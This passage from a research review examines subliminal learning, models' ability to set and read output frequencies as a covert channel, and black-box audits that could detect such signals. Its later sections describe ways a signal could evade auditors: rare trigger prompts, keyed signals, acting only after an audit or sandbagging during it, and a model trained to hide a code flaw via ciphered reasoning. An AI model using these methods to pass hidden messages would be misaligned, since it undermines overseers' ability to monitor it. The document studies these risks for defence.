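| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector | 10,000 | Yes |

At high ranks, training on 25,800 examples twice worked better than training on 10,000 examples 40 times. Feng suggests that this is because new lists supply new divergence tokens, while repeated lists supply the same ones.

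Feng also found that counting answers can miss a trait. In one full fine-tuning run with 500,000 examples, the student almost never output "cat" during the first thousand steps, but the probability it assigned to the word was rising from the start. The default sampler discards unlikely tokens, so "cat" could appear only after its probability passed the cutoff. Some earlier reports of no transfer may therefore be a result of how transfer was measured.

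Together, the results don't support the claim that transfer requires low-rank training, although low-rank training lets it happen with far fewer examples. A developer who uses full fine-tuning on a large set of model-written data can't assume that the effect is absent.

The other half of the argument by Nief and colleagues, that the effect is fragile, is better supported. A student model trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Most of the effect depended on the word "Qwen" in the prompt. When the researchers switched on the trained correction at that word alone, they recovered most of the transferred preference for cats and for eagles.

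### A signal made by selection alone

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, obtained a similar effect without having a teacher write anything. They started with an ordinary preference dataset, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. They then used a model to score each pair for a system prompt s:

score = log [P(r⁺|s,p) / P(r⁻|s,p)] − log [P(r⁺|p) / P(r⁻|p)]

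The score measures how much the system prompt strengthens the model's preference for r⁺, the preferred answer. Suppose the model is normally 3 times as likely to give the preferred answer as the rejected one, and 3.3 times as likely when the system prompt tells it to love owls. The pair then scores ln(3.3/3), or about 0.1, even if neither answer mentions birds. The researchers kept the highest-scoring pairs and trained a student model on them. When the prompt used for scoring asked for answers in Spanish, the student began to answer in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish.

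The explanation rests on an approximation. The log-probability of an answer is roughly an inner product of two vectors, one for the prompt and answer and one for the system prompt:

log P(r|s,p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p,r), φ(s)⟩

Adding a system prompt shifts the log-probabilities of all answers along one direction, and almost every answer has a small positive or negative component in that direction. Each component is negligible on its own, but training on thousands of examples selected for positive components adds up their effects and pushes the student toward behaving as if it had received the system prompt.

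Unlike the number lists, these datasets work across model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on the selected pairs strengthens the intended trait more than training on a random subset. Vo and colleagues report a conjecture by Aden-Ali and colleagues that different models may represent ordinary language similarly but number sequences differently, so a signal in ordinary text is more likely to transfer to another model than one in a number list.

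*Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes a related result in which training on answers to open-ended prompts gave models from three families a preference for a particular leader, place or religion. The paper doesn't consider this strictly subliminal, because the text retained some associations with the target. The training could also produce the wrong preference, as when pro-Stalin data led to a love of Lenin.

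The selected datasets are the purest example of a frequency signal among these experiments. Every answer is an unaltered item from an innocent source, so the only trace is in which items are present and which are missing. The sender would naturally be whoever curates the training data. This could be a model, since developers sometimes use models to filter or rank examples, but in these experiments the researchers chose the trait and ran the selection.

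### Ten generations

Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait persists when each student becomes the next teacher. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that expressed a preference for owls. Each copy then wrote 30,000 number lists, and a filter kept only those made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, had it write 30,000 more, and continued this way for ten generations. They ran three such chains and tested every model on 20 questions that required it to choose an animal, with three answers per question.

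All the teachers' answers mentioned owls. After one step, 55.6% of the students' answers did, and by generation ten, 21.1% did. Most of the drop came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. The untouched base model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers.

The researchers also measured the trait inside the models. They found the average direction in which owl training had moved the teachers' activations, then checked how far each student's activations had moved in that direction. To keep the test independent, they scored each chain using the direction from the other two. In one of the later layers, students at generation ten had still moved between 56% and 58% as far as the teacher.

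A student can carry a trait without showing it under the conditions of a test. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt used in the students' training, the generation-ten students mentioned owls in none of their 180 answers, but the probe stayed positive on every question, at a little over a quarter of the teachers' value. They then added the average difference in activations between a generation-ten student and the base model to the base model's activations. With no system prompt, the steered base model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, while the same procedure with a control student produced no mentions.

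A decoy direction with no connection to owls also gave positive probe readings, so a positive reading is not proof by itself. The steering result is better evidence, but it shows only that the difference is enough to produce the behaviour. An inspector would also need the original teachers and prior knowledge of the trait to build the probe.

The rates describe three particular chains and may not hold for a typical one. Vo and colleagues fixed one random seed in advance and chose the other two because their teachers wrote many usable lists. Among teachers with identical owl scores, the share of output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so few lists passed the filter, and the trait died out. All the chains used the same base model, the same harmless trait and low-rank training, and every generation restarted from that base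 model. Ten generations are also too few to show whether the trait eventually vanishes or levels off.

### From a trait to a message

A model could use this route deliberately only if it could control what the student learned, and so far that control looks poor. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, another trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of cases. A teacher that favored emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". Compared with a control student, the student of a teacher that favored vermilion was about 50,000 times as likely to answer "red", but only 17% more likely to answer "vermilion".

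*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students trained on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. The shift was similar whether the teacher loved the trait, hated it or merely thought about it. The difference was clearer in text, where students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it.

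Morgulis and Hewitt came closest to sending a chosen message. They picked eight phrases, including "AI is superior to humans" and "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", and trained a steering vector to make a model say each one. The steered model then wrote lists of numbers. Student models trained on these lists gave the phrase a higher probability than before, though still a low one. The researchers recovered much more of the message by freezing the original model and training a single vector to predict the lists. This vector closely matched the original steering vector, and adding it to the model could make the model state the phrase.

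The numbers therefore held far more specific information than the students' behaviour revealed. But the researchers chose the phrases and altered the teacher's activations directly, which a model can't do just by answering prompts. Their recovery method also required them to assume the sender had used a single fixed vector, and in preliminary tests it failed with teachers that had only a system prompt.

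The experiments show that many innocuous samples can carry information about a model's state to a successor with the same base model, and that a data curator can produce a similar effect across model families. No model in these experiments chose an arbitrary message, such as a password, and encoded it for a student to repeat. The results of Blank and colleagues suggest that this would be difficult with ordinary prompts, because a trait transfers only if the base model already has a strong internal direction for it. The base model probably has no such direction for a random password, although it does have one for a fondness for owls.

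## Whether models can set and read output frequencies

Models need several skills to communicate a chosen message through output frequencies, whereas subliminal learning happens through training and requires no skill from the model. The sender has to choose a target frequency, such as 80% heads, and hit it across many calls when no call has any record of the others. It also has to hold that frequency steady when the prompt's wording changes. The receiver has to estimate the frequency from a list of samples.

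Researchers have tested most of these skills for other reasons, such as getting models to simulate survey answers or play games that reward unpredictability. Their prompts almost always state the target, so the results show what models can do when asked.

Models seem to have more trouble producing the right output frequencies than knowing what they should be. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per call, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. Strong models could identify uniform random inspection as the best strategy, but they didn't carry it out. An attacker who always hit the least-inspected server would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a uniformly random guard.

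### Why separate calls are harder than a list

If a prompt asks for ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, all in one response, the model can keep count and write seven heads and three tails, which gets the frequency right without any randomness. In ten separate calls, the model can't see its earlier answers, so each call has to give heads a probability of 0.7 and let the sampler pick. If the model reasons before answering, its reasoning has to lead to heads with a probability of 0.7, and it has no direct way to arrange that.

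Another obstacle, Gu and colleagues point out, is that the sampler chooses tokens rather than actions. "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the model has to put the intended probabilities on a later token.

Models can control their output frequencies much more easily when they can see their earlier answers. When Gu and colleagues included all of a model's earlier answers in each new prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro came fairly close to choosing the ten digits equally often, although it tended to jump away from its latest choice. With only the most recent answer in the prompt, it mostly alternated between 7 and the digits 1 and 2. Among lists written in a single response, some repeated the same pattern every ten values, and the first value in every list was still biased, as it would be in a separate call. An agent that can see a log of its outputs is therefore a more capable sender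 than a model that answers isolated prompts.

### How far the frequencies miss

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, compared lists with separate calls on a larger scale. They asked 11 models for 1,000 samples from each of 15 probability distributions, once as a list and once in 1,000 separate calls, and tested whether the results fitted the target distribution. With lists, the median model passed one of the 15 tests (7%), and the best, GPT-4o, passed six. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed none.

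The only success in separate calls was Llama 4 Scout's, on a coin with a 70% chance of coming up "1". For six of the models, the errors on this coin were:

| Model | Error in one list (percentage points) | Error in separate calls (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | Less than 0.1 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2 | 12 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13 | 2 |

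A model that answered "1" every time would have an error of about 30 points. Llama 4 Scout may have succeeded because the target happened to match the way it usually answers. It failed on the other 14 distributions, and when Zhao and colleagues asked it to choose "male" 49.5% of the time, it never did.

However, these tests require more accuracy than a sender needs. With 1,000 samples, a model simulating a 70% coin fails if its share of heads is off by about four points. In the code that uses 80% and 60%, the receiver only has to be able to tell the two settings apart. A model whose share of heads was always ten points too high could still signal to a receiver who knew about the error.

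The coin experiments by Xiao and colleagues are more informative on this point because they cover the whole range of requested probabilities, with 101 values from 0 to 1 and 100 separate calls for each. The average error was about 20 percentage points in all four models tested. A perfect sampler would be off by about 3 points because of sampling error, and a model that always gave the more likely answer would be off by 25. The models were therefore much closer to always giving the more likely answer than to sampling properly.

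Llama 3.1 was reliable when the requested probability was 0 or 1, but a sender that used only those probabilities would encode its message in individual answers rather than in their frequencies.

The models' samples failed the statistical tests at every temperature Gu and colleagues tried, from 0 to 10. At the highest temperatures, the models also often failed to put their answers in the required format. Xiao and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning before the answer from zero to 500 words and found no consistent benefit.

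### What a change of wording does

A model that can reach a given frequency with one prompt may miss it when the prompt changes slightly. When Xiao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the probabilities of both outcomes instead of only the probability of a 1, its average error fell from 25 points to 12. Other models did best with different wordings. When Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose randomly from "left, right, up, down, fire", it favoured "up", but it favoured "left" and "right" when they listed the same words in a different order.

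Zheng and colleagues use the term "stochastic collapse" for the tendency to settle on one or two options. In their coin test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered tails in all 50 English trials but favoured heads in French. Replacing the option labels A to D with shapes, Greek letters or random tags did not make the choices more even, and often made them less even. In another test, they showed models four roses that were identical except for a slight blur on the edge of one, too faint for people to notice. Asked to pick a rose at random, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the blurred one in 44 of 50 English trials and all 50 Chinese trials.

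Output frequencies are no more stable when models are asked for ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues asked for descriptions of people in which 49.5% were men. Llama 3.3 described men 3.1% of the time when gender was the only requirement, and 31.7% when the prompt also specified the distributions of ethnicity, height and coat colour. It was supposed to use seven coat colours equally often, but 96% of the coats were green.

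A receiver would therefore need a baseline for almost every version of a prompt, and using a more capable model may not help. Zheng and colleagues found that models that human users ranked higher chose less randomly, although they tested only seven models and didn't let them reason first.

### Borrowed randomness

Models set output frequencies much better when the randomness comes from outside the model. Xiao and colleagues adapted a standard statistical method called rejection sampling, in which a program tosses a fair coin to get a 1 or a 0 and the model decides whether to keep the result. To get 70% ones, the model should keep every 1 and three in seven 0s (43%). The program repeats this until it has enough results.

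The method reduces the effect of the model's own bias. If the model keeps 63% of the 0s instead of 43%, the final share of 1s is 61% instead of 70%, so a 20-point error in the decision becomes a 9-point error in the result. Llama 3.1's average error fell from 20 points to 6, and the error more than halved for most combinations of model and wording.

Part of the gain came from the new prompt. When the researchers removed the outside randomness by always giving Llama the same proposed result, the error was still only 12 points. This improvement mostly disappeared when they told the model how to calculate the acceptance probability correctly, so better arithmetic doesn't explain it. The full method kept most of its advantage with the same instruction, which supports their view that the outside coin is the main cause. But a model that answers isolated prompts has no program to toss the coin or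 repeat the process.

A model could instead use something random in the prompt. When Gu and colleagues supplied a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could use it to make an evenly distributed choice, and larger ones could produce a bell curve. Models also handled a choice between four directions with unequal probabilities. Given the code for a pseudorandom generator and a seed, Qwen3-8B worked out the correct digit 97.5% of the time without running the code. When the models had to choose their own seeds, the bias returned.

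These results suggest that a model could set its output frequencies quite accurately if each prompt contained something that varied, such as an order number or a timestamp. The model would calculate its answer from that number instead of trying to behave randomly. Gu and colleagues tested only the arithmetic, and they gave the models explicit instructions and let them reason in writing. The models made more mistakes as the calculations became more complex.

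Access to a programming tool does not always help. Gemini models wrote code that called Python's random-number function, but the results were heavily repeated because each call ran in a fresh environment that appears to have started from a fixed seed. Telling the models to take the seed from the current time solved this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the line that did this.

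A model can also collect randomness from its own sampler before it answers. In a method by Misaki and Akiba, the model writes a random-looking string and calculates its choice from the characters. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated patterns in these strings bias the results. In its alternative, the model compares two strings to produce a series of bits, converts the bits into a number between 0 and 1, and uses that number to pick the sample. These methods work in separate calls with no memory or outside program, so they are the most useful to a lone sender. But they require the model to write out the strings and the arithmetic.

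### Training a model to sample

A developer can also improve the skill through fine-tuning. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each training prompt asked for one random number from a stated distribution, and the prompts covered 24 types of distribution. They held back another 12 types, including the biased coin, for testing.

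They compared two training methods. The simpler one shows the model many numbers drawn from the target distribution and trains it to predict them. The other calculates the target probability of every token. Suppose the possible answers are 12, 15 and 40, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is a token. The first digit should then be 1 or 4, each with probability 0.5. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6. Training reduces the KL divergence of the model's probabilities from these targets.

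Both methods reduced the sampling error by a median factor of two to four, including on types of distribution the models had not trained on. The token-by-token method needed only 189 training steps. When the researchers reworded the prompt in four ways, the fine-tuned models' worst results were still better than the original models' best, so the models had not just memorised one form of request. This is the strongest evidence that a model can hold a chosen frequency when the wording changes, at least for requests that name the distribution and its parameters.

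The training also changed the model's answers to requests that never mentioned probabilities. When asked for a random city, animal or food, the original Qwen3-14B put 90% of its probability on an average of 3.5 first tokens. After token-by-token training, that average rose to 536, and the share of distinct answers in 100 samples rose from 11% to 49%. More varied answers can carry more hidden information.

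After the training, scores on grade-school arithmetic problems fell substantially, and most models did worse on a combined measure of general ability, although some of the larger ones improved. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models less likely to work through problems. The better sampling carried over only partly to writing exam questions in which the correct answer should appear equally often in each position. Most models placed the answers more evenly, but several produced fewer usable questions.

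Poor sampling is therefore partly a result of how developers train models. Gu and colleagues' finding that base models choose digits more evenly suggests the same. But choosing more evenly does not necessarily mean that a model can follow a stated probability. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% regardless of the bias stated in the prompt. Baldelli and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach models to follow a stated target, which is closer to what a sender needs, but a developer had to choose to train the models this way.

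### Reading a frequency from samples

Models seem to be better at reading frequencies than at producing them. Llama-3.1-70B judged computer-generated coin flips well, but when Xiao and colleagues had it generate the flips itself, its judgements matched the requested biases much less often, because the flips it sampled didn't have those biases.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* tested smaller open models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers put a sequence of flips in the prompt and measured the probability the model gave to heads on the next flip. Three flips noticeably improved the estimates, but even after 100 the models had not fully matched the coin's bias. Within one family of models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger ones were no better at this.

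The models also gave recent flips more weight. In one test, the coin's chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% after 50 flips, and the researchers fitted a discount factor γ to each model's predictions. Each flip counts γ times as much as the one after it, so γ would be 1 if a model weighted all flips equally. The best fit was 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version.

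This forgetting would make a receiver much less accurate. When the bias is constant and the list is long, a discounted average is only as precise as a plain average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) flips. That is about 21 flips for Mistral and fewer than 3 for the instruction-tuned Llama, however many the sender provides. In the example with 100-sample blocks at 80% or 60% heads, a receiver with Mistral's discount would misread about one block in seven, compared with one or two in a hundred for a receiver that counted every flip equally.

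The calculation may be too pessimistic, because giving old flips less weight makes sense when the coin changes halfway through, and a model might weight them differently when the coin stays the same. Predicting the next flip is also a different task from judging a whole list, which Llama-3.1-70B did well. A receiver could also get the totals without counting the flips itself. The prompts in *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their beliefs, include running totals of heads and tails, and an agent with a programming tool could calculate them from a log.

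### Skill is not use

None of these experiments tested whether a model would signal through its output frequencies without being asked. The researchers stated the distribution they wanted, and when they tested reading, they gave the model the flips and told it what to judge or predict. A model that can set and read frequencies on request may never combine the two abilities to signal unprompted.

A model's bias in coin flips is not evidence of signalling either. GPT 5.1's 84% rate of heads is a product of its training, and no one has shown that it carries a message. To demonstrate spontaneous signalling, an experiment would have to give one instance information that a second instance lacks, without instructing either to communicate. The first instance's output frequencies would have to change with that information, and the second instance would have to act differently after seeing the outputs,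 even though no individual output revealed the information.

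## Whether an auditor can find the signal by repeated sampling

Many auditors can only send prompts to a model and read the answers, without access to its weights, logits or random numbers. Researchers have developed several tests for this situation, mostly to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model or add a watermark. A frequency signal also changes the distribution of a model's answers, so the same tests might find it.

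### Comparing two sets of samples

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked whether commercial services really run the models they advertise. Their auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. Long answers almost never repeat exactly, so counting identical answers reveals little. The auditor instead measures how similar the answers are, using a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

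MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two answers from the trusted copy, b and b′ are two answers from the service, k is a similarity score, and E is the average. If the copy and the service have the same distribution of answers, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The most effective score that Gao and colleagues tried counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

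Suppose the trusted copy gives 70% heads and the service gives 80%. Two answers from the trusted copy match 58% of the time, two from the service match 68% of the time, and one from each match 62% of the time. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.62, or 0.02. To check whether a value like this could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the MMD each time.

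In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten 50-token answers to each, a test by Gao and colleagues had a median power of 77.4% with a 5% false-alarm rate. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, in this case a watermark or weights stored at lower precision. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models from nine providers. Eleven differed from the weights Meta published, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

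The similarity score compares each position separately, so it misses signals that change only the correlations between positions. Suppose every answer consists of two fair coin tosses, and a sender makes the second toss match the first 80% of the time. Each position still has 50% heads, so the MMD is zero and this score can't reveal the signal, however many samples the auditor takes. A score that compares whole answers would detect it, but such scores need many more samples for long texts.

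### Asking each question once

A dishonest provider might notice an auditor repeating the same prompts and send those prompts to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending each prompt to the service only once. The auditor also draws 100 answers to the prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and scores all the answers based on how highly the trusted copy ranked their tokens. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of scores. Over many prompts, the positions of the service's answers should therefore be evenly spread, which a standard statistical test can check.

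Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent only some requests to a substitute model. They averaged the power over every possible share of substituted requests, so that 1 would be a perfect result. Both tests could make 100 calls to the service:

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B with 4-bit weights | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B with 4-bit weights | 0.59 | 0.50 |
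| Gemma 2 9B with 4-bit weights | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B with 8-bit weights | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Hidden system prompts designed to disable a model's safety training were easier to detect, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank-based test. On commercial services, both tests detected a difference from the reference in over 94% of trials for Llama models from Nebius and Novita. The MMD test rejected a Mistral model served by Hugging Face every time, but the rank-based test rejected it only 19% of the time. The results differed because a space was missing at the start of each answer.

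Some frequency signals are harder to find when the auditor asks each question only once. If the sender raises the share of heads on half of the auditor's coin prompts and lowers it equally on the rest, the shifts cancel, as they do for single draws from separate blocks. The rank-based test then does not detect the signal. The MMD test compares several answers to the same prompt, so the two shifts add up.

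Neither test can find a keyed signal that leaves the frequencies at their baseline. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that many different outputs are consistent with the correct distribution, whereas a known seed leaves almost no choice of output.

### Watermarks that repetition exposes

An auditor may be able to detect a distortion-free watermark by repeating a prompt, even though the watermark doesn't show in a single answer. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues developed tests for three families of watermark in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024). The tests compare the service's answers under different conditions or look for repetition that an unwatermarked model wouldn't produce, so they don't need a trusted copy of the model.

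Red-green watermarks use the last few tokens to choose a secret set of "green" tokens, then make those tokens more likely. To test for one, the auditor asks the model to complete a sentence with a random fruit from a list, and varies the opening words and a repeated digit just before the gap. If changing the digit shifts how often each fruit appears in the same way after every opening, the model probably has a watermark. The experiment used ten openings, nine digits and 100 answers for each combination, or 9,000 answers in total.

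Fixed-sampling watermarks, such as the one by Kuditipudi and colleagues, take their random numbers from a fixed secret list and start each answer at a random place in it. The same prompt and starting place always produce the same answer. If the list has K starting places, the expected number of different answers in n calls is

K · [1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ]

If an auditor asks an ordinary model to continue "This is the story of" 1,000 times, for 50 tokens each, almost all the answers should be different. With a watermark list of 256 entries, the auditor would see only about 251 different answers, and with 2,048 entries about 791.

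Cache-augmented watermarks turn off when the preceding tokens have appeared in an earlier answer. The auditor asks the model to choose between two fruits 75 times with the relevant tokens in the cache and 75 times after the cache has been cleared. A difference between the two conditions in how often the model picks each fruit reveals the watermark.

In typical runs on seven open models, each test detected its own family of watermark and did not flag the others. The three tests cost less than $3, $0.30 and $0.10 on average. Gloaguen and colleagues found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. This doesn't rule out a new kind of watermark, since each test is designed to detect the side effects of a particular mechanism.

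Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* that no detectable watermark with a fixed key can exactly preserve the distribution of answers to a repeated prompt, so some exposure is unavoidable. The scheme of Christ and colleagues is consistent with this theorem because it changes the distribution, though no efficient test can find the difference.

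In practice the effect can be obvious. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, tested the default watermark in version 0.30 of vLLM, a program for running language models. With the watermark on, Qwen2.5-7B gave ten identical short answers to 99.9% of trivia questions, compared with 36% without it. The watermark also used the same random numbers for answers that reached the same few preceding tokens. *SOLO* remedies this by letting only one answer per request use the watermark after any given context, which makes the answers within a request exactly independent. But the record of used contexts resets with each request, so an auditor who sends the coin prompt in separate requests should still get the same first answer every time.

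Auditors also have to decide when to stop sampling. If they check an ordinary test after every answer and stop at the first significant result, they will raise too many false alarms. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) solves this with a running score. When there is no signal, the score's expected value is at most 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks it.

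The likelihood ratio for a shift from 70% to 80% heads is a score of this kind, because each draw multiplies it by 1 on average when the true share of heads is 70%. If the true share is 80%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 120 draws.

Su and colleagues designed their tests for the owner of a watermark, who holds the key. They proved that, for any unbiased watermark, the average evidence per token can't exceed the token's entropy. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) applies the same stopping rule to a condensed version of the data. An auditor without a key can use the rule only if they know the baseline.

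### When the trusted copy sends the signal too

The tests of Gao and Zhu can reveal a signal only if the trusted copy lacks it. If the signal comes from the model's own weights, a copy of those weights will produce it too. The output frequencies of the service and the copy will match, and the auditor will correctly conclude that the provider is running the advertised model but learn nothing about the signal.

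An auditor could instead use an earlier version of the model as the reference, which Gao and colleagues suggest for finding out whether a service has changed. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes the distribution. Their test detected training on computer code even when the prompts came from Wikipedia, so an auditor who finds a difference between two versions learns little about its cause. An ideal baseline, such as 50% heads for a fair coin, has the same problem, since GPT 5.1's 84% differs from it and no hidden message is known to be the cause.

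The difficulty is worse for the reasoning that models write before they answer. Anwar and colleagues argue that building a reference for this reasoning is circular, because the auditor would need samples known to contain no hidden messages, and would already have to be able to recognise such messages to collect them. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so one model's reasoning can't reliably serve as the reference for another's.

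An auditor who suspects that a model is leaking a particular fact can run a two-sample test in which both samples come from the same weights. The auditor puts the fact in the model's context for half of the calls and an alternative in the other half, then asks an unrelated question such as the coin prompt. If the share of heads differs between the two halves, the answers carry information about the fact, whatever the true baseline is.

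A difference doesn't prove that the leak is deliberate, since the instruction in the owl experiment would produce a difference too. The auditor also has to guess which fact to vary.

### A gap between two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose judging a suspicious text by how much it helps different readers. They compare a receiver, which may be able to decode the text, with a "Sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that can't. Both attempt a task with known answers, once with the text and once without. The auditor scores each attempt with a utility function, such as the percentage of correct answers.

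If Z is the text, the information that the receiver can use is

I_rec = (receiver's best utility with Z) − (receiver's best utility without Z)

I_sen is the same quantity for the Sentinel. The steganographic gap is I_rec − I_sen, and dividing it by I_rec gives the normalised gap:

1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose Z is a log of coin tosses that encodes one bit. Without the log, the receiver and the Sentinel each guess the bit correctly 50% of the time. With it, the receiver is right 98% of the time and the Sentinel is still right 50% of the time. The gap between them is 48 percentage points, and the normalised gap is 1. If the Sentinel reached 74%, the normalised gap would be 0.5.

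An auditor who measures what the receiver does with the message needs no reference distribution. This method can also work against a keyed signal that is statistically perfect. Even a single bit can produce a large gap if it matters for the task.

Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips using codewords. Each model acted as both sender and receiver, writing reasoning that it later used. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, while another could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. When the second model was the receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 for a Sentinel that knew none of the codewords and 0.29 for one that knew "Sun" and "Moon". When the sender and the Sentinel were the same model, the gap was about zero. Giving the Sentinel more time to reason also reduced the gap, because it worked out the code more often.

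A more realistic experiment used GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on up to 6,000 examples to write its reasoning in a cipher. The model had to hide a flaw in a program so that only a secret input would activate it, and the readers had to recover that input from the reasoning. The gap grew with more training. It was smaller for Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family could partly read the cipher. This complicates an audit of two instances that share weights, because the Sentinel closest in ability to the receiver is another copy of the same model. That copy may also be able to decode the signal, and the gap would then disappear.

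The gap can also be zero when a signal is present. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones, without mentioning nationality. The trained model and an untrained Sentinel both used the summaries to predict the loan decision correctly about 88% of the time. The tone carried information, but any capable reader could use it, so it was not steganography under this definition. The gap could also be zero for the 80% and 60% coin code if the Sentinel can count as accurately as the receiver. An auditor should therefore also check whether the log helps the Sentinel when it shouldn't.

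The result depends heavily on the task. In one test, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve the maths problem, but large when the task was to spot remarks about being tested. An auditor who chose only the first task would have missed the hidden remarks. Anwar and colleagues suggest using many tasks based on specific threats.

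A receiver could also escape detection by acting on the message only after the audit, or by deliberately performing badly during it. A less capable Sentinel can produce a gap even when there is no code, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several Sentinels. None of their experiments used a frequency signal, because each reader received a single piece of reasoning. The definition would allow Z to be a log of many samples, but nobody has shown how well the method works in that case.

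### Signals on rare prompts

All these audits cover only the prompts the auditor tries. If one prompt in a thousand carries a signal, a random set of 25 prompts will miss them all about 98% of the time, and a set of 100 will do so about 90% of the time. An auditor would need about 3,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one that carries the signal, and a single answer to that prompt would rarely be enough to detect a change in frequency.

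In the commercial audits, Fireworks AI's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed the MMD test on Wikipedia prompts but failed it on coding and chat prompts. Changes made for one kind of prompt sometimes show up on other kinds, as the fine-tuning on code did, but an auditor can't count on this if someone has trained a model to behave differently only after a secret phrase.

Rare prompts also limit the receiver, which needs many answers to estimate a frequency. If the receiver reads an ordinary log, the auditor can search the same log and test each repeated prompt separately. As with a list of candidate codes, searching many prompts requires only a little more evidence than testing one. For 10,000 prompts and a shift from 50% to 60% heads, the auditor needs about 460 more draws from the prompt that carries the signal. The receiver has a much greater advantage if it can send the secret prompt to the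 model, because the ordinary log may then contain no trace of the signal.

### What a limited search can guarantee

No auditor can check long texts for every possible change in their distribution, since the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, study what an auditor can achieve by looking only for a chosen set of changes. A distinguisher f is a rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each output, such as "contains a semicolon". For a set of rules F, they define the fooling distance between two distributions as

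dist_F(P, Q) = max over f in F of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|

Each average is the share of outputs that satisfy the rule, so the distance is the largest change in that share for any rule in F. If F contained every possible rule, this would be the total variation distance used in ordinary identity testing.

To detect a distance of ε, an auditor needs at most about d/ε² samples, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is. For a finite list, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. Suppose an auditor has a list of a million rules, knows the baseline frequency of each and wants to detect any shift of ten percentage points. By a standard bound, about 3,500 samples are enough to keep the chance of a false alarm or a miss below 5%, however long the texts are.

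The auditor needs fewer samples for some baselines, because the outputs vary too little for the rules to fit many accidental patterns. Bun and colleagues also prove that if the rules are flexible enough to fit random patterns in a set of m outputs, every test needs at least about √m samples. As with the secret list of favoured numbers, the auditor learns little until outputs begin to repeat.

An auditor with enough samples may still be unable to finish the calculation. By the same bound, about 18,500 samples would be enough for a list with one rule for each possible 128-bit key, but no computer could test every rule. A guarantee is therefore practical when a computer can search the whole list, or when the rules have a structure that allows a faster method than testing each one.

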